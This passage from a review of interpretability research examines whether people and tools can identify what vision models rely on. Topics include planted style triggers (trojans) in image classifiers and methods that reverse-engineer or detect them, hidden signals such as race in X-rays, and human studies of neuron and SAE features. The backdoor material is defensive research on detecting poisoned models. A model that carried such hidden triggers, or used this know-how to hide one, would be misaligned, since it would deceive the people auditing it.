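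The explanations may also have shown the wrong answer's ordinary features instead of the trigger. A search for images that make the model answer "vizsla" can succeed by drawing either a jaguar's coat or a dog. The paper on generating whole images reports this tendency in its own results. Two of Moore and Shriver's captions fit the same pattern, although their method penalises resemblance to the wrong answer. One mentions a dog, which is close to a vizsla, and the other a plate of food, which is fairly close to ice cream. But the same problem exists for forks and doughnuts, and people found those. It would have to be worse for styles to explain the difference, and nobody has measured whether it is.

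The participants may also have been unable to match a style to its source no matter how good the picture was. Kim and colleagues found only weak agreement when they asked people to identify the textures in restyled pictures. Choosing among eight pictures is easier, but neither the benchmark nor the competition report gives a score for people who saw a correct example of the style. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether a low score is due to the tool or the viewer.

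Finally, the finding rests on four styles in one network, two of which work only on a single class of image. Testing a hundred people per tool is enough to show that they missed these four, but four styles are too few to show that styles in general are harder to find than objects.

A fairly cheap experiment could separate most of these explanations. One group would see photographs repainted in the trigger style, a second would see only patches cut from those photographs, and a third would see the tools' output. All three would choose from the same eight options. If the first group failed, the problem would be human perception. If the first group succeeded and the second failed, the problem would be the patch format. If only the third group failed, the problem would be that the tools had not found the style. Researchers could also, without any participants, paste the cut-out patches into ordinary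 photographs and count how often the model gives the wrong answer. If it rarely does, no search for an effective patch could be expected to find the style. The experiment should use several networks and a few dozen styles.

### Tools that reconstruct whole-image triggers

Some security researchers already search for triggers that change the entire image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, train a small network to transform ordinary images so that the suspect model gives a chosen answer. The transformed images must stay close to the originals and all produce nearly the same values in a small part of the model's activations. The second condition is there because a planted trigger tends to have the same internal effect whatever else is in the picture. The method flags the model if the search finds a transformation that works on more than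 80% of images.

This method correctly classified 93% of 40 small image classifiers as planted or clean. Half of them had a filter over the whole image as the trigger. TABOR classified 53% correctly, barely better than chance. *InverTune* (2025) reports that a related method, for models that match images with text, can also reconstruct global transformations.

These results suggest that software can recover at least some whole-image triggers, but in both cases the reconstruction serves to flag or repair a model. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people could identify the filter from the transformed images. Their method also assumes that the trigger changes the image only slightly, whereas repainting a photograph in jaguar spots changes it a lot. An obvious next step would be to run the method on the benchmark's four styles and show people the results.

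### Finding a fault without a list of suspects

Participants in the multiple-choice test knew that the model had a fault and which wrong answer it caused, and the true trigger was always among the options. An auditor of a real model may have none of this information.

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, studied an earlier step, which is noticing that a model is unusual at all. They compared 24 oddly trained versions of ResNet-50 with 12 normal ones, using four heatmap methods and one form of feature visualisation. For a given photograph, let z be the picture that a method produces for the suspect model, and z₁ to z₁₂ the pictures for the normal models. The anomaly score is

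A = (average distance from z to the zᵢ) / (average distance between pairs of the zᵢ)

where the distance is a standard measure that agrees well with human judgements of similarity. A score near 1 means that the suspect's picture differs from the normal ones about as much as they differ from each other. A method detects a model if the model's average score over 50 photographs is higher than that of every normal model.

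All five methods detected the only model with a texture-related fault, which had been trained on restyled images. But its accuracy had fallen to 60%, so the problem was noticeable without a visualisation. The methods mostly missed subtler faults. None detected a model trained on photographs with blurred faces, or any of three models trained without one of the classes. For planted triggers and misleading cues, the results depended heavily on the method. Integrated gradients detected all four models that had learned to use a class number printed in the corner of the image, but only one of six with a planted trigger. The feature visualisation method detected all six models with a trigger, but only one of the four that used the printed number.

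Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy by using normal models that differed only in their random starting point, so failing it is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favour. A high score also means only that the method detected a change, and a person would still have to work out what had changed.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that problem with human participants in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The researchers trained models to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, even for models that ignored it. On X-rays of hands, the heatmaps' similarity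 to an ideal heatmap of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that did not.

The blurred background, the closest of the three to a texture, was the hardest to detect. Heatmaps did not reveal it reliably. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user defines with example images, and it did not reliably reveal the blur even when the user tested for it specifically.

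In the accompanying study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one group about possible spurious signals. Unwarned participants gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heatmap, TCAV or a list of influential training images. The explanations made them slightly more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to raising one, because users must first name the concept they suspect.

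A reply to this work, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the explanations contain more information than people get out of them. The paper replaced the human viewer with a classifier trained to detect from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a spurious signal. One of the signals was faint random noise over the whole image. The classifier was right 72% of the time on one set of simple computer-generated shapes and 99% on another, where chance is 50%. On the second set, it was still right 98% of the time when the image contained no noise and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such heatmaps that would alert a person, although they did not run a study to check. The classifier was trained on heatmaps from 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound, an advantage auditors rarely have.

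## What happens when a model relies on image signals people cannot see?

An image classifier learns whatever makes its answers more accurate, including patterns too faint for people to see. The bird classifiers, for example, came to depend on JPEG compression. A faint pattern can still be a strong signal, because a network can add up tiny contributions from every pixel. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature multiplies each number by +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern, and adds up the results. Raising every number that is multiplied by +1 by 4/255, and lowering the others by the same amount, increases the total by about 48. Moving each number up or down by 4/255 at random typically changes the total by less than 1, because most of the changes cancel out. A person would have trouble seeing either change or telling the two apart.

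### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such a signal a *non-robust feature* if it helps with the task but a tiny change to the image can reverse it. In a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, let f(x) be the strength of a feature in image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label y:

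E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the most harmful small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

To find out whether networks learn such features, the researchers built a training set in which the visible content did not help predict the label. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose a class at random, adjusted the pixels very slightly until the classifier predicted that class, and replaced the original label with it. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labeled "ship". They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

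The new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. A person would have seen only photographs with random labels and learned nothing from them. The classifier must have learned from the tiny adjustments, and what it learned also worked on unadjusted photographs.

Adjusting a photograph of a dog towards "ship" might add a trace of something visible, so the researchers made a second training set in which the new label depended on the old one. All dogs, for example, were labelled as horses. A classifier that relied on visible content would be wrong on nearly every test photograph, but the one trained on this set was right 43.7% of the time. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the first kind of training set gave 87.9% accuracy and the second gave 64.4%.

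Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. The usual explanation formats support this conclusion. For instance, the top examples for such a feature would be ordinary photographs, and viewers would notice the dogs and ships in them rather than the feature itself.

### Are these features real?

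In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made sets of images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained networks on each set by ordinary classification and by three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing added noise. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could work from its activations, as a fraction of what the same method achieves with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. They therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

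This is a good reason not to call the features useful in general. It matters less for explanation, because even if the features are shortcuts, the classifier still depends on them and people still cannot see them.

Some imperceptible changes fool a model without using any feature of the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the relabelling experiment, then trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If an adversarial change to an image also affected the copies, it probably used a pattern that networks generally learn from these data. If it fooled only the original, they called it an adversarial bug. Many of the successful weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used non-robust features. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring images chosen to fool only one network restored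 that network's correct answer about 86% of the time. An explanation of a bug would apply to only one network, while an explanation of a non-robust feature could apply to many.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image. On tissue slides, the network trained only on relabelled images was right 59% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays checked for pneumonia, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

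They also trained networks to resist small adversarial changes, which discourages the use of non-robust features. On the tissue slides, this lowered accuracy from 89% to 76%. But when they altered the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar faults, the resistant network was right 46% of the time and the ordinary one 25%. Heatmaps for the resistant networks followed the anatomy more closely, while those for ordinary networks looked almost like noise. A hospital that insisted on visible features would therefore lose some accuracy on familiar images and probably gain some when conditions changed. The size of these changes is uncertain because the images were only 32 pixels wide and the faults were artificial.

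### Traces of the camera and the file

Cameras and image software also leave patterns in images. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of these patterns in 47 visual encoders. A visual encoder is a network that turns an image into an activation for use in other tasks, such as image search. They processed photographs in known ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the activation alone. A linear classifier only scores the activation along fixed directions, so it succeeds only if the encoder represents the information in a fairly simple form.

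The classifier had to identify which of six JPEG compression settings had been used, and guessing would be right 17% of the time. With image-text encoders such as CLIP, its accuracy on ImageNet images could exceed 80%. Accuracy could also exceed 80% when the classifier chose among three levels of sharpening or three amounts of resizing. Encoders trained on images without labels or captions generally kept the least information about processing.

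The camera is harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 95% of each photograph, leaving too little for the encoders to recognise the subject. They also made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test data. Predictions of the manufacturer, out of nine, were more than 20% accurate with every image-text encoder and more than 30% accurate with some, compared with 11% for guessing. This signal is weak, but the encoders received only a thin border of each photograph.

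These traces also affect which images an encoder treats as similar. The researchers used 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its match in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. An encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect could fall below 85%.

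Compression had a similar effect on nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an image according to the training images most similar to it. Ramos and colleagues arranged the data so that training images of the wrong classes shared the test image's compression setting and those of the right class did not. In this extreme arrangement, accuracy fell considerably for some encoders. When they assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal.

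An encoder does not have to keep these traces. When the researchers trained an image-text encoder on pictures with randomly changed colour and blur, it retained much less information about how images had been processed.

Unlike most non-robust features, these have exact names, such as "JPEG quality 75". But someone who reads the label cannot tell by looking which photographs it applies to, except probably for the strongest sharpening setting. Software can often detect the setting from the file, so an inspector with the right tool could predict when the feature fires.

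### Race in medical images

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists know of no reliable visual sign of race in them. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. They measured success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On three large collections of chest X-rays, one type of network reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for identifying Black patients. On the collections it had not trained on, it reached 0.96 to 0.98.

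The obvious explanations did not account for how well the networks recognized patients' race. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a list of each patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels to hide bone density, but networks trained on these images still reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the journal version of the study, gives an AUC of 0.81 from mammograms and 0.61 from breast density and age together.

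Five radiologists then examined heatmaps and found no part of the anatomy that the networks consistently relied on. When the researchers covered the highlighted region of each chest X-ray and ran the same network again, its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 for both Black and White patients. The highlighted regions therefore mattered, but much of the signal was elsewhere. The researchers also divided the X-rays into a 3 by 3 grid and trained new networks with one of the nine squares missing. The AUC for White patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed, so no single square was necessary. Networks given only one square reached AUCs between 0.60 and 0.88, with the lowest scores along the bottom row.

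Further experiments filtered the waves that make up an X-ray image. A low-pass filter keeps only the low-frequency waves, which removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high-frequency ones. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were obviously blurred, while those trained on high-pass images did well even when the anatomy had disappeared and the radiologists on the team could not tell the image was an X-ray. A narrow band of high-frequency waves was enough for an AUC of 0.84 for White patients.

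The researchers trained a new network for each filter setting, so the filtering results show that information about race is available in many parts of the spectrum. A network trained on complete X-rays might use only some of that information. Still, the results rule out a single location or scale that an explanation could point to as the only source.

Part of the signal could come from how hospitals take the images, since machines, exposure settings and technicians' habits may differ between groups of patients. Medical classifiers do learn such differences. For example, *AI pitfalls and what not to do* reports that models meant to detect COVID-19 learned to recognise which institution an image came from. Banerjee and colleagues accept that these differences may contribute but doubt that they fully explain the signal. Their networks worked across several hospitals, and in two of the collections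 all patients went through the same locations and procedures. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because technicians in many hospitals could adjust a machine in similar ways for similar patients. A more direct test would be to change the exposure or contrast of an X-ray and check whether the predicted race changes.

Networks can also learn this information without being trained to. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease and retrained only its last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The activations therefore contained information about race, although this does not show that the network's diagnoses depended on it. If they did, a radiologist could not tell by looking at the same X-rays. Comparing error rates between racial groups could reveal the harm if the records include race, but it would not identify the signal responsible.

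### Sex in photographs of the retina

Predicting sex from photographs of the retina seems to pose the same problem, but researchers have made more progress in finding the signal. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) report that an earlier study's network, trained on nearly 1.8 million images, reached an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this figure. The following year, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close, with an AUC of 0.93, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to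 78.6% on photographs from another source.

Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a retinal image, according to earlier experiments that Delavari and colleagues cite. This does not prove that people can't see the difference, because ophthalmologists look at thousands of retinas but normally have no reason to guess the patient's sex and check the answer. Networks also need many training images to learn this task. With two or three thousand, they reached AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.75.

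Heatmaps have helped researchers form hypotheses about these signals but not identify them. Delavari and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retinas of people with diabetic eye disease. In correctly classified photographs, the heatmaps highlighted the macula, the central area of the retina, in women. In men, they highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels further out. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in men and women, but acknowledge that the maps only show which regions influenced the classification, not which features in those regions the network used.

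Conventional measurements of the eye have been more informative. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple statistical model that combines 42 measurements, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it, into a score between 0 (more typical of men) and 1 (more typical of women). *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that an earlier version reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. In people over 40, the AUC was about 0.80. On average, women have a more oval optic disc, blood vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener colour around the disc.

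A person can understand each of these differences, so at least some of the information about sex can be put into words, but it would be harder to use by eye. In the study of people over 40, the average score was 0.64 for women and 0.35 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in both groups, so the groups overlap a lot even when a computer combines all 42 measurements. The measurements also fall well short of 0.97, although the studies used different populations and cameras, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much information the measurements miss. A measurement that predicts sex is not necessarily one the network uses. To check that, researchers would have to alter the measured property in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changes.

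*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) used heatmaps and feature visualisation to identify possible sex differences in the retina, tested them statistically, and planned to examine whether they could become part of diagnosticians' training. Such training would also test whether the explanation helps people classify new retinas. The test photographs should come from a different camera, since a lesson about greenness may fail when the colour balance changes. A comparison group should practise with feedback but without the explanation, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of practice.

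### Pairs of images that differ in one property

Lang and colleagues used counterfactual images to study how exposure affects chest X-ray classifications. These images are altered so that the classifier's answer changes. Comparing one with the original can show *what* the classifier responds to as well as where.

The simplest way to produce a counterfactual is to adjust an image's pixels until the classifier's answer changes. Ilyas and colleagues altered their photographs this way, but the originals and altered versions look identical. To get a visible difference, researchers can use an image generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. For example, they find the list that reproduces a particular retinal image, then change one number at a time and check the classifier's output. If changing one number raises the output for "female" from 0.2 to 0.8, they show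 people the image before and after the change. They repeat this for several patients so viewers can see what the pairs have in common.

The generator makes the difference visible, but it also introduces patterns from its own training data. Suppose the women in that data had greener retinas and most of their photographs happened to come from a camera with a slightly soft focus. One number in the list might then control both greenness and softness. Viewers would see both change and might conclude that the classifier responds to softness, even if it responds only to colour. Researchers can check this by editing real photographs with ordinary software, changing the colour in one copy and the focus in another. If the softer copy gets the same score as the original, the softness in the generated images came from the generator's training data and not from the classifier.

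A generator can also leave out the signal the classifier relies on. Its X-rays may look convincing but lack the faint fine detail in which Banerjee and colleagues found information about race, and then no pair of generated images could show that detail. One warning sign is that the classifier's output changes when the generator copies a real image without editing it.

Editing real photographs also shows how much of the effect viewers have identified. If viewers say the altered retinas are greener, researchers can add the same amount of green to real photographs. Suppose this raises the model's average output from 0.2 to 0.4, while the generated images raised it to 0.8. Greenness then accounts for about a third of the increase. Viewers have not yet identified the rest, which may include differences too faint for them to see.

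## Can people locate and name the features of current vision models?

Researchers deliberately chose planted styles and invisible signals as hard cases. Colin and colleagues instead tested people on features that models ordinarily use, sampling several hundred from each of six vision models. They asked people to point to the features in new photographs or describe them in words. People usually pointed to roughly the right place, but they did better with an older type of model than with general-purpose models of the same size. Their scores also tended to be lower for models whose features spread over much of the image.

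### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Early comparisons between models relied on lists of concepts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, they took the strongest 0.5% of its activity across all the images and measured how much the area of this activity overlapped with the area of each concept, using the same score as *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They counted a neuron as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

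As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron that responds to something familiar scores badly if the list has no name for it. The list was weakest for simple visual properties. In the first layer of one network, where colours and textures dominate, people accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of labels written by other people. In the fifth layer, which detects more objects and parts, the figures were 71% and 91%. The 0.5% rule also disadvantages diffuse features, because it keeps only the few strongest spots of a feature that responds moderately across whole photographs.

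Researchers can also measure how much of a model's behaviour familiar concepts account for. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fits a simple formula that predicts a model's answer from the concepts present in an image, giving each concept a positive or negative weight, and then adds a few directions from the model's own activations to cover what the formula misses. For a classifier that only separated indoor from outdoor scenes, six concepts such as sky and floor reproduced 95.7% of the answers. With 16 types of scene, 29 concepts reproduced 46.2%, and eight extra directions raised this to over 75%. A formula that used all the activations reached 78%, so the eight directions covered nearly all that such a formula could add. For a model that identifies bird species, a list of 112 attributes reproduced 29.4% of the answers.

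People may still be able to understand the part that the concepts miss. One of the extra directions responded most to castle-like buildings, which are easy to name. The concept list for the 16 scene types contained only objects and their parts, so any texture that the classifier used would also have been left unexplained.

A longer list of concepts would explain more of the model but be harder to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues had 125 people study either example images or explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The people given concepts marked which ones were present in a photograph, and everyone guessed which of four answers the model had given. With 8 concepts, people recognised 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32, they recognised 56.8% and took 46 seconds.

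The researchers recommend a limit of 32 concepts, but the results don't suggest that performance collapses at that point. People guessed the model's answer correctly 63% to 65% of the time however many concepts were listed, compared with 60% for those who saw only example images. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts. The limit is based partly on preference. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

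The choice of labelled photographs also affects which label a neuron gets. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the same 123 neurons using two sets of photographs, 60 of them got very different labels. One was labelled a pool-table detector with the first set and a horse detector with the second.

### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict a neuron's behaviour. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Across nine models and 767 neurons, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No newer or larger model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

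The new images in this test came from the extremes of each neuron's activity. In a follow-up with two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activity. Scores dropped sharply, and people who had seen synthetic pictures instead of photographs did little better than guessing. So people can recognise the images that a neuron responds to most strongly without knowing much about its usual behaviour.

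*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) used the same task to compare 80 neurons in ResNet-50 with 80 directions learned by a method similar to an SAE. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments. In all three, participants did better with the directions, especially in the deeper layers. Removing a direction also generally affected the model's output more than removing a neuron.

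The same researchers noticed a shortcut in the task. If the least activating images show monkeys, a participant can reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the feature responds to. They tried to prevent this by matching the categories in the two sets of images. The directions kept their advantage, but the matching was only partly successful.

Colin and colleagues measured the shortcut more directly. They replaced the nine most activating images with nine from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The task therefore inflates scores by different amounts for different models.

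Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. If the gains are instead measured as a share of the points available above each baseline, they are almost equal, at 57.5% and 56.9%. By either measure, the original three-point difference is not evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

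### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Participants in the newer tasks have no second image to rule out. Colin and colleagues used six vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and compute an activation for each. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images (*supervised* training). The other four are foundation models, meant as a basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

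The researchers trained an SAE on the final activations of each model. For each of 559 photographs covering the broader categories in ImageNet, they picked the three features that most influenced the classification. Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic picture, nine top images and their heatmaps. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

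In the first task, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be most active. A heatmap of that photograph served as the answer key. The researchers made it with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect. Let p be the share of pixels in this heatmap with a value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let p_μ be the share with a value no higher than the average. The score, called *localizability*, is

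s = 0.5 × p/p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the most active pixel scores 1. If a feature is so concentrated that 80% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel at the 90th percentile of activity scores 0.75. If only half the pixels are below average, the same click scores 0.9.

Colin and colleagues call this scale "chance-anchored" because they treat 0.5 as the chance level. However, clicking pixels at random would score 0.75 − 0.5p_μ on average, which is 0.35 in the first example and 0.5 in the second. Random clicking scores lower on concentrated features, so it cannot explain why models with such features scored higher.

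People do not guess at random, though. Someone who always clicked on the main object might do quite well without understanding the feature, because the features in the study mattered for classifying the photographs and many of them were probably on that object. A comparison group that clicked without seeing any explanation would show how much such guessing contributes to the results.

In the second task, people described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops from the nine top images. It averaged 0.19 for descriptions paired with images of the wrong feature, and the highest scores were about 0.35. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table shows the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

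| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on the first three measures. SAE quality does not seem to explain this. When the researchers trained a second SAE for each model and kept only the features found in both, localizability changed by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

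The choice of heatmap method matters more. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC, every model's score fell. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored lowest. The evidence that people struggle to locate features is therefore stronger for these two models than for foundation models in general.

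People were most confident about DINOv2, although it ranked last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Average confidence varied little between the models, so it barely indicated which ones people misunderstood. This is a problem for any audit that relies on reviewers to notice their own confusion.

A plausible description can also be wrong. For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds mostly to fur, the description "the top of a dog's head" would probably have scored well against nine photographs of dogs. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot directly show whether a description captures the feature. A prediction test on new images would be stricter.

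### Do better models have less understandable features?

Colin and colleagues compared the scores with how well each model classifies images, divides them into labelled regions, and recognises which regions belong to the same object. They found no significant correlation and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated.

Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With six data points, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.81 or below about −0.81. The correlation between plausibility and performance at labelling regions was −0.77, and those between the three interpretability measures and classification accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60. These results are compatible with either no relationship or a substantial trade-off.

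The concentration of a feature's activity was a much better predictor. The researchers measured it from the heatmaps of the top images with the formula

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 for a perfectly even heatmap and 1 if all the activity is in one pixel. A model's average H had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

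Models also scored higher if they agreed more with people about which broad kinds of things are similar, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85 on one of two data sets. The study's six models are too few to separate this effect from that of concentration.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature gives people no clear part of the image to focus on. But the explanation formats may be part of the problem. Heatmaps and the synthetic pictures, which were made with Fel and colleagues' method, are poor at showing properties of the whole image, such as the amount of fine detail. Diffuse features may therefore be hard to convey in these formats even if they aren't hard to understand.

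An earlier result fits this explanation. Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants whole images without heatmaps and found no reliable link between how concentrated a neuron's activity was and how well people did (correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14). However, they compared neurons within each model, while Colin and colleagues compared averages across models, and the two-choice task has the shortcut described above. Repeating the newer tasks with and without heatmaps would test the explanation better.

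### Features without a location

The clicking task works only if a feature has a location. A contrast feature has a nearly even heatmap, so tiny differences determine which pixels rank highest. Even someone who understood the feature perfectly would do no better than guessing, because there would be no correct place to click. If the heatmap is completely even, the formula divides zero by zero.

The study also left out many of the features that would have exposed this problem. Colin and colleagues excluded any feature that was active on more than 10% of the squares in their images, which removed between 7 and 90 candidates per model. The sample probably still includes some diffuse features, since a feature active on every square of one photograph in twenty would qualify. But a feature that responds to a common property of whole photographs, such as sharpness, could easily exceed the limit.

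The researchers took this cut-off from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which argues that such frequently active features are meaningful. Sun and colleagues removed these features' directions from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer frequently active features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect, so the frequent features reflect something in the model and are not just a by-product of training the SAE. Some of them track how far a word is from the start of its sentence or paragraph.

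Nobody has shown that the features excluded from the vision study are as meaningful as those it included. Asking people to sort whole photographs could test whether they understand the excluded features, since someone can recognise blur without being able to point to it in any one place.

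## What do top examples and short labels leave out of a language model's features?

People usually learn about a language model's features from top examples and short labels. There are far too many features to label by hand. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions each on one layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers therefore have one language model write the labels and another check them. This method works well for features that respond to a particular word or subject, but less well for features that also respond weakly to other things, act in groups, or are active on much of the text.

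### How a machine labels a feature

Korznikov and colleagues used a common method to label features and score the labels. For each feature, they collected up to 15 top examples and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, briefly describe what they share, such as "math expressions". They then gathered 100 new passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the label to predict which passages activate the feature. The label's score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5. The labels for one standard type of SAE averaged 0.90.

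This test is called *detection*. In another test, *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the scoring model judges whether they are the ones the label describes. In *simulation*, the scoring model predicts the feature's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Only simulation tests whether a label conveys how strongly the feature fires, but it takes much more compute.

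### Scoring a label without reading it

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scoring model needed the label to get it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked this with simple rules that use neither the label nor the text. It used fuzzing results for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features. In the tests of 500 features, the software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature fires and 3.6 in passages where it does not. One rule was given the number of marks in the non-firing passages and answered "no" whenever a passage had that number. Averaged over the two kinds of passage, it was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels. Another rule, which had to infer the number from the marks in each test, reached 90.2% on another 500 features,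 where the language models reached 84.4%.

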